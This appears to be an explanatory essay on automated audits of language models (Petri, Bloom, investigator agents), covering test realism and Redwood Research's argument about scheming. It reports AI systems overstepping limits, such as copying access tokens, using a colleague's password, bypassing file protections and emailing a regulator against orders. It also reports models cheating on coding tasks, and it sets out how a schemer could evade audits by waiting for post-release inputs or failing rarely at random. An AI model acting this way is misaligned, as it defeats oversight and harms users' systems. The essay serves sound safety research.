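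Bloom's developers also tested the whole system on models with known faults. They gave a model secret instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as flattering the user, and compared it with the same model without those instructions. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the ten faults. The exception was self-promotion, which was just as common in the ordinary model.

Bloom averages over scenarios that a model wrote to draw the behaviour out. Real users' requests have a different distribution, so Bloom's percentages don't measure failure rates in use. The percentage also depends on which model plays the user. One planted fault was a tendency to become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. With most models playing the user, the faulty target scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one, but with GPT-5 the gap was 1 point.

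The ranking of models can also change with the audit's settings. The researchers ranked four Claude models by bias towards their own work and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, but 0.38 when they varied how long the auditing model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly every setting, so that result is more reliable than the order of the other three.

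### Training a model to write the right question

Petri's auditor works from written instructions and starts afresh each time. A developer can instead train a model for this kind of search. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained such models, which they call investigators, in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, a paper associated with the non-profit laboratory Transluce. An investigator receives a behaviour, such as a particular false statement, and writes prompts intended to make the target produce it.

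Many prompts could work, and the aim is to draw from all of them in proportion to their plausibility:

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p_0(x)\; p_f(y \mid x).$$

Here $y$ is the behaviour, $p_0(x)$ is the prior probability of the prompt $x$, and $p_f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target $f$ responds to $x$ with $y$. A prompt scores well only if it is both natural and effective. The researchers first trained a model to infer from a response a prompt that might have caused it, and then used reinforcement learning to make the model's prompts more effective.

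DeepMind's penalised search for offensive replies has the same ideal solution if the reward is $\log p_f(y \mid x)$ and the penalty strength is 1. In practice, though, DeepMind trained its red model to look for one kind of failure, while an investigator takes the behaviour as an input and doesn't need new training for each behaviour.

Transluce's later work also tries to say how often a behaviour occurs. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* carries the laboratory's summary, which describes agents that write realistic prompts and a lower limit on the frequency of the behaviour. A standard inequality shows how a search can yield such a limit. If $D$ is the distribution of ordinary prompts, $q$ the distribution that the agent has learned to write and $p(x)$ the chance of the behaviour on prompt $x$, then

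$$\log \Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{behaviour}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log p(x)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, D).$$

The last term penalises the agent for straying from ordinary prompts. For the railway chatbot, an agent that writes only about shared bookings would give a lower limit of one in a million, the same figure as the weighted search. If prompts about lost luggage also cause leaks, the true rate is higher, but the lower limit still holds. A small lower limit is therefore not reassuring, because the agent may have searched badly.

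### Scenarios that look like tests

An invented scenario can give misleading results if it describes something that never happens, because a failure in it then has little bearing on real use. The target model may also recognise the scenario as a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

Petri's scenarios contained many clues that they were tests. In one, the messages carried dates from 2024, before the end of many targets' training data. Anthropic also found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as human users did. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible moves back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes typically cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by 47%.

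A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used a stricter measure. They showed a judge model one audit and one real session and asked it which was the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses wrongly. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart.

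Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tools and code to copy from. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two other methods. In the first, the auditor drafts four versions of each move, revises each version twice using feedback from a copy of the target, and uses the one the copy rates most realistic. The second, called DISH, runs the target inside real coding software such as Claude Code, which supplies real system prompts and tool definitions.

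In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took public recordings of real programmers working with a coding agent, cut each one partway through, and had the auditor continue from there.

| Method | Target | Win rate without it | Win rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of real prompts, tools and code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
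| Drafts revised on the target's advice | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Drafts revised on the target's advice | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Real coding software (DISH) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Real coding software (DISH) | GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Continuation of a real session | Three models | 29% | 42% |

The rows used different judges, scenarios and real sessions, so they don't show which method is best. The last row may overstate how realistic the invented continuations were, because the judge also saw the real opening, and a partly genuine transcript should be harder to spot. Its score looks close to ideal only because the original sessions scored just 43% against other real sessions. OpenAI's test of simulated coding tools avoided the problem of the shared transcript by asking a judge to compare two endings of the same session.

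Adding realistic details helps less when the scenario itself seems like a test. Kissane and colleagues tried their library on a scenario in which the target learns that it will be shut down and can prevent it. With the library alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the seed in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten seed raised it to 19.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. A perfectly realistic audit of an extreme situation might therefore still look like a test to the target, as the real situation would.

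### More realism, different behaviour

Making audits more realistic has had mixed effects on behaviour. In Kissane and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks about as often as before. In Petri 2.0, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the researchers had made the opportunities less obvious and some models missed them.

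Ahlqvist and colleagues found that when the auditor revised its drafts, GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from actions such as emailing a regulator after a blunt order to stand down, when no human could be reached. The revised audits were more realistic and no longer created that situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests that the plain audits stated openly, but it complied more often when the harm built up gradually during routine work.

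A lower score in a more realistic audit may mean that the model behaves well under normal conditions, or that the auditor has stopped presenting the temptation. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that audits kept less closely to their seeds as realism rose, with the steepest drop for GPT-5.5. Realism still improved among the audits that stayed on their seeds.

They also tried using the same amount of compute to let the auditor search for longer instead. With 235 turns rather than 30, and permission to go back and try other paths, it found worse behaviour than the revised drafts did, but its transcripts looked less realistic. Even the most realistic path had a win rate of only 18% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for the revised drafts. A developer should use the compute for longer searches to find as many failures as possible, or for realism if they suspect that the model behaves well only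 in tests.

The information the auditor receives can matter as much as the scenario. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri with four pairs of auditor and target, usually 20 times per condition. Giving the auditor a real code base lowered the average score for cheating on coding tasks from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs already scored near the minimum. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target on a related test raised the score in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

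Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues gave the auditor the summary of the related test without the transcripts. They had expected the transcripts to help by revealing the target's habits, but the auditor had probably learned what kind of trap to set. The effect disappeared when the researchers described the same behaviour differently, and neither resource had a consistent effect on flattery or on compliance with harmful instructions. A developer who got an average of 1.7 from Petri could easily have reported that the target rarely cheats, when a better-informed auditor would have given the same target a 6.1.

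### What a clean search says about scheming

A scheming model, which deliberately works against its developers' safety measures, has a reason to behave well in audits. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that searching for bad behaviour might expose a schemer, but that finding none can't give strong evidence that a model isn't scheming.

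The essay puts a number on "strong". Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. The developer wants a procedure that blocks 95% of schemers and only 10% of harmless models, so that the overall chance of releasing a schemer is 1%. The strength of a pass is then

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not scheming})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{scheming})} = \frac{0.90}{0.05} = 18,$$

which the essay rounds to 20. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, multiplies the odds that the model is harmless. At the start the odds are 4 to 1. A factor of 18 makes them 72 to 1, so about one passing model in 73 is a schemer. The essay guesses that a behavioural search might achieve a factor of 2, which leaves one in nine.

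The argument rests on two strategies that would let a schemer pass. The first is to misbehave only on inputs that testers could not have made up. In the essay's example, a model waits for a context of at least a million tokens, with research papers, software and experimental results from two months after its release. The second is to misbehave at random and very rarely, as in Ziegler's example. This works even if the model can't tell tests from real use.

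Some invented numbers show how well the second strategy works. The essay assumes that a developer can test a model on about 0.1% as many inputs as it will receive in use. Suppose there are a million tests and a billion uses, and the model attempts something catastrophic once in 200 million inputs. It will make about five attempts in use, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. The chance that the tests catch an attempt is only 0.5%, so a clean result is very weak evidence that the model is safe, with a Bayes factor of about 1.005. The strategy fails if the model will have only a few chances to cause a catastrophe, because it can't let most of them pass.

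Searching harder creates a different problem, because with enough optimisation testers can make almost any current model do something terrible, even one with no hidden plans. Petri's findings about clean water and sugar support this premise, since those models behaved alarmingly in a test without any sign of a long-term plan. Testers would then have to decide whether they had caught a schemer or confused a harmless model. According to the essay, most searches will probably end in doubt about this or about whether the search was thorough enough.

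### Testing the premises

The weakest premise is that a schemer would carry out its strategy without mistakes. Redwood Research acknowledges that the model would have to be very reliable, since it may have to work out afresh each time whether to hold back. Suppose it slips once in 1,000 audits, and a harmless model never does anything similar. A clean run of 555 audits, the number in Anthropic's first trial for each model, gives a factor of about 1.7. A clean run of 3,000 gives

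$$\frac{1}{0.999^{3{,}000}} \approx 20.$$

The best reply to the essay is that automated auditors make it practical to run 3,000 audits. This works only if a model's slips are independent and a judge can recognise them. If harmless models also fail half of such campaigns by doing odd things, the factor by which a pass favours the model being harmless drops to 10. A model that slips once in a million audits would pass almost any campaign. The reply is therefore strongest for the first models capable of scheming, which may be careless, and the essay concedes that these might be easy to trick.

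Developers can partly measure how often auditors miss a bad model by planting one. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had teams of researchers investigate it without telling them the goal. Anthropic's *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026) studied models that the company had trained to sabotage it openly, which is the easiest kind of sabotage to detect. To apply such results to a model that had learned to hide on its own, a developer would have to assume that it and the planted models hide equally well, and the essay expresses doubt that anyone could be confident enough of that.

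Real sessions weaken the first strategy, because a model that waits for convincing inputs may mistake a continued session for real work. They don't defeat a model that waits for events after its release, since no recording made before the release can contain those events. Testing throughout deployment would supply newer sessions, and Redwood Research recommends this in related work on AI systems that monitor other AI systems. According to the essay, a schemer asked to write test inputs could also leave clues in them. The same risk applies when copies of the target advise the auditor on realism.

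None of these replies deals with rare random failures, so the essay's main conclusion still holds for a capable and patient schemer. The essay suggests that a developer in a hurry should still search, but put about three times as much effort into other control measures, which limit the damage a model can do even if it is scheming.

### Invented tools and real ones

The target of an ordinary Petri audit can't hurt anyone outside the test, because its tools are simulated. When GPT-5.5 emailed a regulator, the auditor made up the response and no real regulator received the message. Simulating the tools also makes the audit somewhat less accurate. Anthropic warns that an auditor may be unable to simulate complicated software or large calculations, and Gupta and colleagues say that simulated tools can't capture behaviour that depends on real consequences. DISH surrounds the target with real software,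 but the auditor still invents the results of the target's actions.

An agent with real tools can overstep its instructions on real systems, even when nobody is trying to make it fail. Lim and Neo cite cases that developers found by monitoring the use of agents inside their own companies. In one, a user asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep a job running. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens, which work like passwords, to another computer so it could restart the job. Anthropic found rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions to reach a user's goal.

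With simulated tools, the copied tokens would have been fictional, but an auditor would first have had to think of a stalled job and leave suitable tokens within the agent's reach. Simulation is therefore a safer way to test an untried agent, but a clean result in simulation doesn't show that the agent is safe to connect to real systems.

Lim and Neo's continuation audits test for the same tendency to go beyond what the user has authorised. The simulated user asks for ordinary work and the auditor puts an obstacle in the way. In one scenario, the agent's password for a code repository doesn't work, but a colleague's is in a nearby file. In another, the file the agent has to edit is write-protected. In a third, there is no obstacle and the user only asks questions about the code, to test whether the agent makes changes that nobody asked for.

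The researchers ran each scenario with Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, starting from the same 100 real sessions. The agents used the colleague's password in 1% to 6% of sessions, and across all three scenarios the rates ranged from 1% to 94%. The choice of scenario affected the rate far more than the choice of model, and each model had the highest rate in one of the three scenarios. Most of the agents' conduct was mild, with average scores for exceeding the user's instructions between 1.4 and 1.5 out of 10. When the researchers added an explicit rule against getting around file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did it.
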